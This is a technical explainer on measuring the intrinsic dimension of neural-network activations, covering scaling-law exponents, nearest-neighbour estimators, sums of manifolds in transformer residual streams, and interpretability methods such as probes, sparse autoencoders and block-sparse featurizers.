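In particle physics, d is known before training. The networks in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* learn the squared scattering amplitude of a collision from the momenta of the particles. Each of the n outgoing particles has three momentum components, and its mass then fixes its energy. Conservation of energy and momentum removes four degrees of freedom, leaving d = 3n − 4. Computers can calculate the squared amplitudes almost exactly, so the loss has practically no floor, unlike in language modeling.

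The study covers 11 processes with two to five outgoing particles, such as a top quark pair with a Higgs boson, or a Z boson with up to four gluons. The table shows the dataset-size exponents for networks with a million parameters. The constant 4 was fixed beforehand, but the paper treats 4/d only as a lower limit on the exponent.

| Outgoing particles | Number of processes | True d | 4/d | Fitted exponent α | 4/α |
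|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.72 and 2.24 | 2.3 and 1.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.23 to 1.93 | 2.1 to 3.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.93 to 1.00 | 4.0 to 4.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 5.2 |

The exponent falls as the true dimension rises, and different processes with the same number of particles have similar exponents, especially at four particles. This supports the idea that the dimension strongly affects how fast the loss falls. But for three or more particles, 4/α is only about half the true dimension, and in one case even less, so estimating the dimension from the loss curves alone would give about four for the processes with eight dimensions.

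According to the paper, the linear-piece argument underestimates how fast error falls with dataset size because a network can also learn how the function curves around each training point. If the pieces are cubic, the earlier formula (k + 1)p/d gives an exponent of 8/d for the squared error. The predicted exponents for three, four and five particles are then 1.6, 1.0 and 0.73, close to many of the fitted values. But choosing 8 after seeing the fitted exponents doesn't test the formula.

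One process that produces two particles, a W and a Z boson, has an exponent below the supposed lower limit. The paper suggests that this is due to sharp features of the amplitude, where the theory's smoothness assumption fails. The amplitude changes steeply when the outgoing particles leave close to the direction of the incoming ones, and in low dimensions a larger share of the data lies near these features.

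The exponent also depends on the amount of data and the type of network, even though d stays the same. For the top quark pair with a Higgs boson, where d is 5, the paper fits the exponent for the number of parameters, the one in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. It was 0.60 with 100 training examples, 1.00 with 10,000 and 1.85 with 100,000. Only the first is below the limit of 0.8, which the paper attributes to the lack of data. For the same process, a transformer designed around the symmetries of relativity had a dataset-size exponent of 1.30 instead of 1.93, though the paper reports that this network was hard to tune.

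The activations gave a much better estimate of d than the loss curves. The paper applied TwoNN to at least 10,000 activation vectors from the last hidden layer, and the estimates were close to the true dimension for nearly all the processes. About 10,000 parameters and 10,000 training examples were enough, and sometimes fewer. The estimates were least accurate for the processes with eight and eleven dimensions, and on some datasets they were slightly too high after training on more than 100,000 examples. They remained accurate when the networks received the raw momenta instead of combinations that already respect the symmetries.

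In this experiment, a nearest-neighbour estimator recovers the dimension known from the physics, but converting the loss curve's exponent into a dimension does not. This case favours the estimator because most of the dimensions are low and the networks must represent every variable that affects the amplitude.

An example in the paper shows that two points on the loss curve can predict the rest better than the dimension does, even when d is known exactly. For a process with two photons and two gluons, the losses of two networks trained on 100 and 320 examples gave an exponent of 0.94. That exponent predicts that 17,000 examples would bring the error down to 0.001, which matched the full set of experiments. The limit of 4/8 would have given 560,000, about 30 times too many.

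### An exponent without a network

Clustering gives a power law that depends on the dimension but involves no learned function. The k-means cost is the sum of the squared distances from each data point to the nearest of k centres. On a d-dimensional manifold, k centres divide the data into patches whose width is proportional to k^(−1/d), so the lowest possible cost falls as k^(−2/d). The exponent ε = 2/d is called the quantization exponent. Zador proved the law for flat space, and Gruber extended it to manifolds in 2004. The 2 in the exponent is therefore proven for the best possible centres as k grows, without assuming how smooth a target function is.

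*Fast k-means Seeding Under The Manifold Hypothesis* measures this exponent on images, image and text embeddings, and data from sensors and scientific experiments. It reports clear power laws and compares their exponents with estimates of d. This is a cleaner design than the tests on language models because the estimates of d are independent of the exponents and the constant cannot be adjusted. But the paper tests whether dimension governs how well centres can cover the data, and a network's loss could follow a different exponent on the same data.

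The exponent and the neighbour distances may also reflect different scales. If d is 20, using 1,000 times as many centres halves the mean squared distance from points to their nearest centre, but makes the patches only 1.4 times narrower. The fitted exponent therefore describes the data over a narrow range of coarse distances. A nearest-neighbour estimator compares points that are much closer together, where thin directions or noise may raise the dimension. The centres also add error, because finding the best ones is computationally hard and practical methods only approximate them. If the two values disagreed, it would be difficult to tell whether the data departed from a manifold or the two methods measured it at different scales.

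## What adding several manifolds together does to the estimate

In the smallest GPT-2, the measured dimension was at least 90, while 4/α was 53. Sharma and Kaplan suggest, as one possible explanation, that transformers and ResNets "may mix and superimpose different data manifolds upon each other", which would make the measured dimension higher than the true one. They did not test this conjecture.

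The paper first attributes the mixing to "non-ReLU activations", but that can't be the cause in standard ResNets, which use ReLU. Later, for GPT-2, it instead attributes the mixing to the residual structure and attention. This is more plausible because both add vectors together.

### The terms of the sum

A transformer layer usually consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the residual stream after i blocks as

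$$H_{i+1}=H_1+\sum_{j=1}^{i}F_j\bigl(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_j)\bigr),$$

where H₁ holds the initial token vectors and F_j is what block j adds. RMSNorm rescales every vector to the same length before the block processes it.

An attention block's output is the sum of the outputs of its heads, small attention units that work in parallel. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, therefore write a transformer's output as the initial embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP. This gives 1,057 terms for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads.

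Some newer models do not use a plain sum. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), Kimi K3 computes its hidden state as a weighted combination of at most nine earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the input.

Skip connections also make it harder for a network to discard information. A plain layer can remove a property of the input by giving the same output whatever the property's value. A block with a skip connection can only remove it by adding the exact negative of the vector that carries it. Sun and colleagues observed this kind of cancellation in Llama 2 7B. The fourth of its 64 blocks adds enormous values to a few coordinates of a few tokens, and these values stay in the stream until the 62nd block adds similar values with the opposite sign.

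Adding a term can therefore shrink the spread of the activations. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measures the effective rank, a linear dimension that equals k when vectors spread equally over k directions. At the most compressed point of two language models, adding the attention output raised the effective rank by about 5 per cent on average, and adding the MLP output lowered it by about 7 per cent.

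### The dimension of a sum

Let x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂), where m₁ is a position on a manifold of dimension d₁ and m₂ a position on one of dimension d₂. A small change in m₁ moves x along the first manifold's local directions, and a small change in m₂ moves it along the second's. If m₁ and m₂ vary independently, the local directions of the sum are those of both parts together, so

$$d=d_1+d_2-s\le D,$$

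where s is the number of directions the parts share and D is the ambient dimension. Two line segments that point the same way add up to a longer segment, with d = 1, while segments that point in different directions fill a parallelogram. In a wide layer, small manifolds rarely share directions by chance, so their dimensions usually add.

If two manifolds have dimensions 3 and 7, their sum has dimension 10. Their union has dimension 7 if we define its dimension as the highest among its parts, and a pooled estimate would fall between 3 and 7.

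Luttrell (2018), in *Using Self-Organising Mappings to Learn the Structure of Data Manifolds*, illustrates the difference between a sum and a product with images of two moving objects. If a separate sensor records each object, the data form a product. If one sensor records both, the two images add. When the objects rarely overlap, few pixels receive light from both, so the sum is almost the same as the product. Frequent overlap makes the structure harder to see but doesn't change the number of degrees of freedom.

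The formula fails if one variable controls both parts. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to add numbers modulo 53. The network represented each number by angles on two circles, with frequencies 10 and 19. If a continuous quantity t set these angles to 10t and 19t, the sum of the two circle components would trace a closed curve around a torus as t ran from 0 to 2π. This curve has dimension 1, even though the circles lie in perpendicular planes and their dimensions add up to 2.

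With a small sample, TwoNN would overestimate the curve's dimension. For circles of radius 1, neighbouring windings of the curve are about 0.3 apart. With 100 random points, a point's nearest neighbours often lie on a different winding, and the Poisson law gives an average TwoNN estimate of about 1.65. With 10,000 points, the neighbours lie along the same winding, and the estimate is 1.

### A transformer with known parts

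In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences that five hidden processes generated together. At each step, the model received one token that encoded the outputs of all five processes, with nothing to mark the separate parts. Two numbers are enough to describe what the earlier tokens reveal about the state of each process.

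A network could represent this information by keeping a value for every combination of states, which takes 242 directions, or by adding five two-dimensional parts in perpendicular subspaces, which takes 10. After training, 11 directions held 95 per cent of the variance in a model of width 120. Larger models gave similar results, so the network learned the sum even when it had room for the 242-direction representation.

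The subspaces were not quite perpendicular. Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time and counted the directions needed to describe the resulting activations. The five counts added up to 14, but describing all the activations together took only 12 directions, so the subspaces shared some directions.

These are linear dimensions. A nearest-neighbour estimate could not have distinguished the two representations, because the processes were independent and even the 242-direction version would lie on a curved set of at most 10 dimensions. The experiment shows that a transformer can add manifolds without raising the dimension much above that of the information it needs, but the experiment had only five parts, all relevant to the task.

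### Parts of different size

When the parts lie in perpendicular subspaces, their squared distances add:

$$\|x-x'\|^2=\|f_1(m_1)-f_1(m_1')\|^2+\|f_2(m_2)-f_2(m_2')\|^2 .$$

A large part therefore affects which points are neighbours much more than a small one does. For example, if we choose a random angle on each of two circles in perpendicular planes, with radii 1 and 0.001, the sum has dimension 2. The table gives the average TwoNN estimate that the Poisson law predicts.

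| Number of points | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 |

With 1,000 points, a point's nearest neighbour along the large circle is about 0.003 away, and the small circle can add at most 0.002 to that distance, so the estimate falls between 1 (the large circle alone) and 2 (both circles). At 10,000 points the estimate is slightly too high, because the small circle curves noticeably within a neighbourhood. PCA with the usual cut-offs would miss the small circle at any sample size, since that circle accounts for only a millionth of the variance.

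A part's size need not reflect its importance. The small circle might determine a model's next word, yet an estimate from 1,000 points would mostly miss it. The estimate also includes every large part, whether or not the task needs it. If five dimensions of an activation determine the answer and thirty others of similar size are left over from earlier layers, the dimension of the sum is 35. This is the simplest version of Sharma and Kaplan's conjecture.

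### When only a few parts are active

Most concepts are irrelevant to any given text, so Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe an activation as the sum of points from a few of many manifolds. Superposition arises when the flat subspaces containing the manifolds have more dimensions in total than the activation space. The paper presents this as a working model rather than a claim about real networks.

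In this model, the dimension at a point is the sum of the dimensions of the manifolds active there. But estimating it requires neighbours with the same manifolds active, and these can be very rare. If 4 of 100 manifolds are active at each point, there are 3,921,225 possible combinations. With 10,000 points and equally likely combinations, only about 13 pairs of points would share one. The sample would need about 8 million points for a typical point to share its combination with two others.

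Adding manifolds together can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the manifolds are 100 circles of radius 1, each in its own plane, with all the planes perpendicular to one another, and four circles are active at each point. The true dimension is 4 everywhere. The squared distance between two points is 8, minus 2 cos θ for each circle that is active in both, where θ is the difference between their angles on that circle. For a given point in a sample of 10,000, the other points divide up by the number of active circles they share with it as follows:

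| Active circles in common | Expected number of points | Smallest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,471 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 1,457 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 70 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0 |

The two nearest neighbours usually share two circles with the point and have almost the same angles as it on both. Their distances from the point are slightly above 2, and nearly all of that comes from the circles they don't share. The ratio of the two distances is therefore close to 1, so the average TwoNN estimate is about 39, almost ten times the true dimension.

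The estimate is too high even though every part is relevant, so this effect is separate from that of irrelevant parts. Real activations are probably less extreme, because some concepts are far more common than others. Common combinations therefore recur, and neighbours may have the same largest parts. But published estimates for language models often come from about 10,000 texts, which is very few if activations are sums of this kind.

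Local PCA has the same problem. Mackey and colleagues' network had a residual stream of width 16, and its second task was to reproduce a list of eight numbers, most of them zero. The circles for the addition task took up four directions and the list took up eight. When Mackey and colleagues applied PCA to each activation's nearest neighbours, the local directions were noisy because the neighbours differed in which list entries were nonzero. They got much better results by using the network's derivatives to map the local directions of the inputs to directions in the activations, which avoids looking for neighbours among the activations.

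### What else enters the distances

In some models, one of the parts added together represents a token's position in the text. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's initial embedding, whereas Llama models build position into the attention calculation. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of image transformers, proposes that an activation is a sum of points from convex sets, one set for each attention head, and that one of these sets may reflect the token's position.

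A position signal can add at most about one dimension, but a strong one would also make neighbours of tokens at similar positions. Sampling every text at the same position removes the variation in the signal. Sharma and Kaplan did this at several positions in GPT-2, and the estimates hardly changed between positions.

A few coordinates can also be much larger than the rest. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reviews earlier work on these outliers, including the finding that a few large coordinates can dominate Euclidean distance. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest coordinate accounts for about 9 per cent of the total variance on average, ranging from 1 to 17 per cent across models, and that the top five account for about 19 per cent. In an activation with 4,096 coordinates, an even split would give each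 one 0.02 per cent. Shares of this size distort distances but don't completely determine them. If one coordinate held nearly all the variance, it would lower the estimate, as random brightness did for the handwritten digits of Ansuini and colleagues.

Differences in vector length can raise the estimate. In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) studied the vectors that language models use to represent their vocabularies. In many dimensions, two vectors of length ρ in unrelated directions are about 1.41ρ apart, but a very short vector is only about ρ away from both. A few hundred short vectors can therefore become the nearest neighbours of most of the vocabulary, at almost equal distances.

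Earlier MLE estimates for Pythia's token embeddings rose from 27 for a model with 160 million parameters to 122 for one with 12 billion. After Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors, the estimates were between about 10 and 17 at every size. Rescaling all vectors to the same length had a similar effect, except for GLM-4.7, where it raised the estimate from 71 to 90 because hundreds of near-zero vectors shared one direction and became almost a single point.

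Quemy also reran Robinson and colleagues' test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens. Removing the short vectors lowered the median dimension at small radii from 507 to 41, so the very high small-radius values in GPT-2 seem to come mostly from differences in vector length. The test rejected the manifold hypothesis for three tokens before the removal and two after.

Sums can also produce short vectors, because a point with fewer active parts is usually shorter. In the example with 100 circles, a point with no active circle would be exactly 2 away from every ordinary point, and about 95 per cent of ordinary points have no other neighbour that close. A few such points would raise the estimate further.

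Adding more terms also makes distances grow, as Schulte and Rügamer observed in language models as depth increased. If a new term varies independently in many directions, it adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. This pushes the ratios between neighbour distances towards 1 and raises the estimate.

Normalisation then changes the distances again. RMSNorm multiplies each vector h by √D/‖h‖, which puts all vectors on a sphere. This removes variation in length, so it can lower the dimension by at most one. For example, activations that differ only in length become the same point.

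The rescaling also changes each part, because the factor applied to it depends on the size of all the others. A few tokens have enormous values, and dividing each of their vectors by its length nearly erases everything else in it. Sun and colleagues found that the normalised vectors of these tokens are almost constant. Each block processes the normalised vectors, so an estimate from the raw stream includes differences in length that do not affect the next block. Schulte and Rügamer leave the last layer out of most of their plots because the final normalisation changes its activations drastically.

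### Measuring the heads separately

One way around these problems is to estimate the dimension of each term before the network adds it to the others. Basile and colleagues did this for the attention heads of five large image transformers, including CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. They passed 80,000 ImageNet pictures through each model and estimated the dimension of every head's output with TwoNN. For comparison, they counted the principal components needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance.

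The TwoNN estimates rose in the first half of the network and fell towards the last layers, while the number of principal components rose throughout. The two numbers were similar in the early layers. The first component alone explained about half of a head's variance in the early layers and about a tenth in the late layers. Basile and colleagues conclude that early heads produce nearly flat sets of points and late heads produce increasingly curved ones.

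Curvature is a plausible explanation, but directions of small variance could contribute to the same pattern. A flat set with many such directions would also need many components to reach 99 per cent of the variance, while a nearest-neighbour estimator might miss most of them. The rise and fall of the TwoNN curve also appears within single heads, so the shape seen in whole activations does not depend entirely on adding many terms.

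The heads all process the same picture, so they must share much of their variation, and their dimensions can't simply add up. A transformer of this size typically has 24 layers of 16 heads and a width of 1,024. If each of the 384 heads had a dimension of 10 and they all varied independently, the total would be 3,840, more than three times the width.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured the summed output of the heads in an attention block of a language model. Its effective rank was only about 60 per cent of the model's width, although the heads have enough dimensions between them to fill that width. The figure was about 90 per cent for MLP outputs and for the residual stream. Wang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to overlap between the heads' subspaces and to the matrix that maps the heads' outputs into the stream.

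These are linear dimensions, and 90 per cent of a width of 4,096 is about 3,700. Cheng and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimensions on the order of ten for models of the same width. A sum of many curved or rarely active parts could produce this gap, because the parts together spread over thousands of directions while few of them vary near any one point. A single strongly curved manifold could also produce it.

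Basile and colleagues also found evidence that the full sum contains variation a task doesn't need. They classified pictures with CLIP-like models by choosing the text description whose vector best matched the picture's. For some tasks, certain heads or groups of heads gave better matches than the complete output. Giving more weight to the relevant principal components of the separate terms brought accuracy close to that of retraining the model.

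### What the theorem on Lipschitz maps still allows

Schulte and Rügamer's theorem seems to rule out Sharma and Kaplan's conjecture, because a chain of Lipschitz layers can't raise the dimension. A sum of Lipschitz functions of the same input is also Lipschitz, so adding terms can't produce more dimensions than the input has.

The conflict disappears because Sharma and Kaplan's "true dimension" counts only the features the task needs, which may be far fewer than the input's dimensions. When an image's label depends on a single pixel, a plain network can discard the other pixels, but a residual stream keeps them unless a later block cancels them. The last activation can then have any dimension up to that of the images without contradicting the theorem.

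The theorem also doesn't limit estimates at a finite scale. The curve that winds around a torus has dimension 1, and the sparse sums have dimension 4, but a sample of ordinary size gives higher estimates for both.

It is unclear whether any of this explains the value of 90 for GPT-2. Sharma and Kaplan estimated the dimension separately for the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs and their combination in each layer. If every layer added independent manifolds of similar size, the estimate for the combined stream should climb with depth, but it stayed roughly constant after the first layer. This is only weak evidence against a steady build-up, because TwoNN usually underestimates dimensions near 100 and might miss a further rise.

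Their experiments with teacher networks can't settle the matter either, because the students were plain networks without skip connections or attention. When those students learned a sum of separate functions, the measured dimension was still well above 4/α, so such a gap does not require a residual stream. A direct test would train networks with and without skip connections on the same task of known dimension and compare the estimates from their last layers.

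## Studies that separate the manifolds inside real models

Separating an activation into its manifolds and examining each one would make Sharma and Kaplan's conjecture about superimposed manifolds easier to judge. Researchers have done this for a handful of concepts, mostly ones with a natural order, such as dates and counts.

### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for representations that need several directions and don't split into separate one-dimensional ones. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to do arithmetic with days and months, for example to work out which day comes four days after Saturday.

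The arithmetic matters because a language model could pick up a circle from its training text and never calculate with it. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) made a table of which of 10,000 common words appear in each chunk of Wikipedia text. PCA on the twelve columns for the months gave a circle before they trained any model, because the month words co-occur in a pattern that follows the calendar. A small autoencoder that compressed each chunk's 10,000 entries into 1,000 numbers also placed the months in a circle.

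It is also unclear whether the weekdays form a circle, which has dimension 1, or only seven points arranged around a centre, which have dimension 0. The answer depends on whether the positions between the points mean anything. Engels and colleagues report that the circles represent time as continuous. Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation in Llama 3.1 8B from the average of the "Wednesday" activations to that of the "Thursday" activations, and the probabilities of the two words changed smoothly. But they moved in straight lines between neighbouring averages, and a model with only seven meaningful points could show the same smooth change.

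*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests how Llama 3.1 8B represents weekdays, using 6,720 prompts that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The paper argues against a continuous ring, on which one might expect intermediate degrees of confidence to move the activation along the arc between the two days.

### A curve that counts characters

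Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line holds. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and examined the residual stream in the early layers.

A linear probe, which predicts a quantity from an activation by linear regression, recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95 per cent of their variance. The curve has intrinsic dimension 1 and linear dimension about 6. The probe can't detect the bends because it only needs one direction along which the count rises steadily.

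Gurnee and colleagues explain the bends as a compromise. If 150 counts lay on a straight line with enough space between neighbours, the largest counts would need very long vectors, and normalisation would undo most of the spacing. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar length.

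They tested in two ways whether the model uses this curve. First, they removed the subspace that contains it, which raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. Second, they took a prompt whose last line held 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count. Doing this only within the subspace's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. These results are strong evidence that the model relies on the subspace. However, individual activations scatter around the curve, and another set of probes had a typical error of five characters.

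The curve is itself the sum of the outputs of the important attention heads in the first layer. Each head's output appears to lie along a single straight direction, and only their sum is curved. If five such heads varied independently, their sum would have dimension 5. The sum has dimension 1 because the same count controls all the heads, as with the two circles in Mackey and colleagues' network for modular addition.

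Near its end, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so the sum of the two representations varies in two dimensions. A flat boundary then separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied this boundary to real text, a token before a true line break scored higher than a token elsewhere 91 per cent of the time.

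They could do all this because they knew what to measure and could label every token with its exact count. They warn that the approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts that don't reduce to a known number.

### The Manifold Probe

Modell's Manifold Probe is a general method for concepts with known values. It estimates one term φ(z) of the additive model from activations x labelled with the concept's value z, such as activations for song titles labelled with release dates.

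An ordinary linear probe has a fixed target, usually z itself, and finds the weights that predict it best from x. The Manifold Probe searches for the target as well. In the first stage, it finds a function f, weights w and a constant b that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(z)-w^\top x-b\right)^2\right],$$

with f required to have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would fit perfectly. It then looks for the next best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and continues in this way. Each f is a smooth curve made of many short polynomial pieces, with a penalty for bending too much.

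In the second stage, the probe finds the direction that carries each function. For each f_k, it regresses the activations on f_k(z), which gives a vector u_k. With K functions, the estimated manifold is

$$\hat\phi(z)=u_1f_1(z)+\cdots+u_Kf_K(z).$$

The first stage works because, if the rest of the input is independent of z, the other terms average to a constant over all inputs with the same z. The average of w·x is then w·φ(z) plus a constant, so the functions of z that a linear probe can read are linear combinations of the coordinates of φ(z), up to a constant. If months lie on a circle, the probe finds the sine and cosine of the month's angle. It can't read the month's number as accurately, because the number jumps from 12 to 1 while the position on the circle barely changes.

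The independence assumption is doubtful for real data. Musical styles change over the decades, so the estimated curve for release dates may include some of the model's representation of style.

Modell tested the probe on Llama 2 7B with the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and of 17,381 places in the United States. Modell took the activations from the last token of each name, fitted the probe on half the data and tested it on the other half. For release dates in layer 16, the best function was very close to the year itself. After a rotation that makes the functions easier to interpret, the five leading ones roughly separated the decades, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on the test half. For places, many of the 32 leading functions picked out individual states, and the best function was easier to read than latitude or longitude.

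A place has two coordinates, so the estimated sheet has intrinsic dimension 2, even though those 32 functions bend it through up to 32 directions. Modell set this dimension by describing places with latitude and longitude, rather than measuring it, so the probe would still estimate a two-dimensional sheet if the real representation also varied with population.

To test whether the model uses the date curve, Modell took 1,400 works and added 100·φ̂(z) to the activation of the title's last token, for every year z from 1950 to 2020 and in each layer separately. Modell then measured the probability that the model gave a release year within two years of the target. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and was gone by layer 20. Steering barely changed the probability that the model answered with a year at all, except when the target was in the 1950s.

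This shows that the directions carry information about dates that the model uses. It is weaker evidence that the model reads a position on the curve, because adding 100 times the estimated term without removing the original one pushes the activation far from its usual range. The method also needs many more labelled examples than the activation has coordinates. Modell estimates tens of thousands for the largest models.

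### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It describes each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(xW),\qquad \hat x=cD.$$

The rows of D are the directions, and c holds one coefficient for each. Training adjusts W and D so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x while most coefficients are zero. Researchers call a direction together with its coefficient a feature, and hope that each feature corresponds to one concept.

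If concepts lie on curved manifolds, one feature can't represent a whole concept. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three possible results. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the manifold's subspace and is active for every point on it. In shattering, separate features cover separate stretches of the manifold. In dilution, many overlapping features cover the manifold and no small group is enough.

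They prove that capture is possible for a manifold that spans k directions when the overlap between any two features (their inner product, as unit vectors) is below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve that spans six directions, like the one for character counts. Prieto and colleagues' results suggest that related concepts may not meet this condition. In their autoencoder, the direction for "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas", so training favours overlap between the directions for words that appear together.

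Because ReLU makes the coefficients non-negative, two directions can only reach the points between them, so a circle around the origin needs at least three directions.

Bhalla and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and summed points from four randomly chosen manifolds to make each data point. The autoencoders had 512 features, and the number allowed to be active at once ranged from 3 to 25. They captured the manifolds best at intermediate numbers of active features, shattering them when too few were active and diluting them when too many were.

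Each point in these data has an intrinsic dimension between 4 and 8, depending on which manifolds are active. There are 194,580 possible combinations of four manifolds, so the two million training points supply only about ten per combination. A nearest-neighbour estimator would have the same difficulty here as with the sparsely active circles of the previous section. In one respect the test may be easier than a real network, because the 48 subspaces have at most 126 dimensions in total and fit into 128 dimensions without superposition.

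Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 32,768 or 65,536 features for activations with 4,096 coordinates. To find the manifolds independently of the autoencoders, they applied PCA to activations from prompts that varied one concept at a time, such as temperature, age, colour or year. They then counted the features needed to reconstruct each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving well past the point where the number of features matched the number of directions the manifold spans, so the autoencoders had diluted the manifolds. For years, some features responded to the decade and others to the last digit.

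The number of active features therefore does not indicate the dimension of an activation. As an activation moves along a one-dimensional curve, a dozen features may turn on in sequence, several at a time. The researchers also choose the number of active features in advance, usually 64, 128 or 256 per token, rather than measuring it.

Features that belong to the same manifold tend either to be active together or to exclude one another. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by fitting a statistical model to these pairwise relations. In Llama 3.1 8B, they recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and also found a group for imprecision in scientific measurements, which they had not looked for. They call the method a workaround because features that respond to several concepts make the groups unreliable.

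### Why a model of unions cannot recover a sum

Many older methods for finding manifolds assume the data lie on a union of manifolds, so they assign each point to one manifold and then describe each group. In a sum of manifolds, every point contains contributions from several, so it cannot be assigned to just one.

Allowing uncertain assignments doesn't let a mixture model add contributions from several manifolds. Suppose one manifold contributes (1, 0) to an activation and another contributes (0, 1), so the activation is (1, 1). A mixture model gives each manifold a probability and uses these probabilities to average the contributions. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the average always lies on the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it can't equal (1, 1). The probabilities represent uncertainty about which manifold is responsible, but in this example both are fully present.

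Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose block-sparse featurizers, which are designed for sums of manifolds. The method groups directions into blocks, for example of three, and for each activation keeps only the few blocks with the largest total contribution. Coefficients within a chosen block can take any value, including negative ones, so one block can represent a whole circle. The researchers compared several methods on artificial sums of known manifolds, and measured how much of the variance of each manifold's contribution a single unit recovered. The union method in the table is a mixture of factor analysers, which models the data as a set of flat patches.

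| Method | Variance recovered | After changes by Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.53 | – |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| SMixAE (another multi-dimensional method) | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| Best possible | 0.99 | – |

Adding the contributions instead of averaging them improved the mixture from 0.38 to 0.88, so the averaging caused most of the failure. The block-sparse methods had an advantage because the artificial data follow the model that inspired those methods.

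Nobody knows the true parts of real activations, so Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each method needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 separate directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. For DINOv3, an image model trained on unlabelled images, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Even when Fel and colleagues allowed up to 16 directions per block, blocks used about three on average.

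That figure is a linear dimension. They measured it with the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction. A circle has a stable rank of 2, although its intrinsic dimension is 1. They also found that a single block of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, represented the orientation of curved lines, which earlier studies had found spread over many neurons and features. Orientation is one number, so the set has intrinsic dimension 1. The block's activity contained loops that wind once, twice and three times as the orientation turns through a full circle. These loops held 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance, each in its own plane. If the two directions within each plane share the variance equally, the stable rank is 1/0.295, or about 3.4. An average stable rank of three is therefore compatible with concepts that vary in only one way.

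Block-sparse featurizers also don't determine the number of parts. Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more blocks, larger blocks or more active blocks. Multiplying the number of active blocks by three would give a total that depends on the settings.

### Two quantities that do not add

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a case where plain addition fails. They gave Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. The activations traced a curve when μ varied from 300 to 700 with σ fixed at 100, and a second curve when σ varied from 20 to 200 with μ fixed at 500.

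The curvature affects the model's output. Moving an activation in a straight line from μ = 300 towards μ = 700 made the model's predictions far too spread out at the halfway point. Moving it along the curve kept the spread close to 100.

If the two quantities added, one could predict the activation for any pair from the two curves:

$$x(\mu,\sigma)\approx x(500,100)+u(\mu)+v(\sigma).$$

Here u is the change along the first curve and v the change along the second. Sarfati and colleagues fitted smooth curves, added them, and compared the result with the average activations for lists with other combinations of μ and σ. The predictions clearly missed the true sheet, and the researchers suggest that μ and σ interact nonlinearly.

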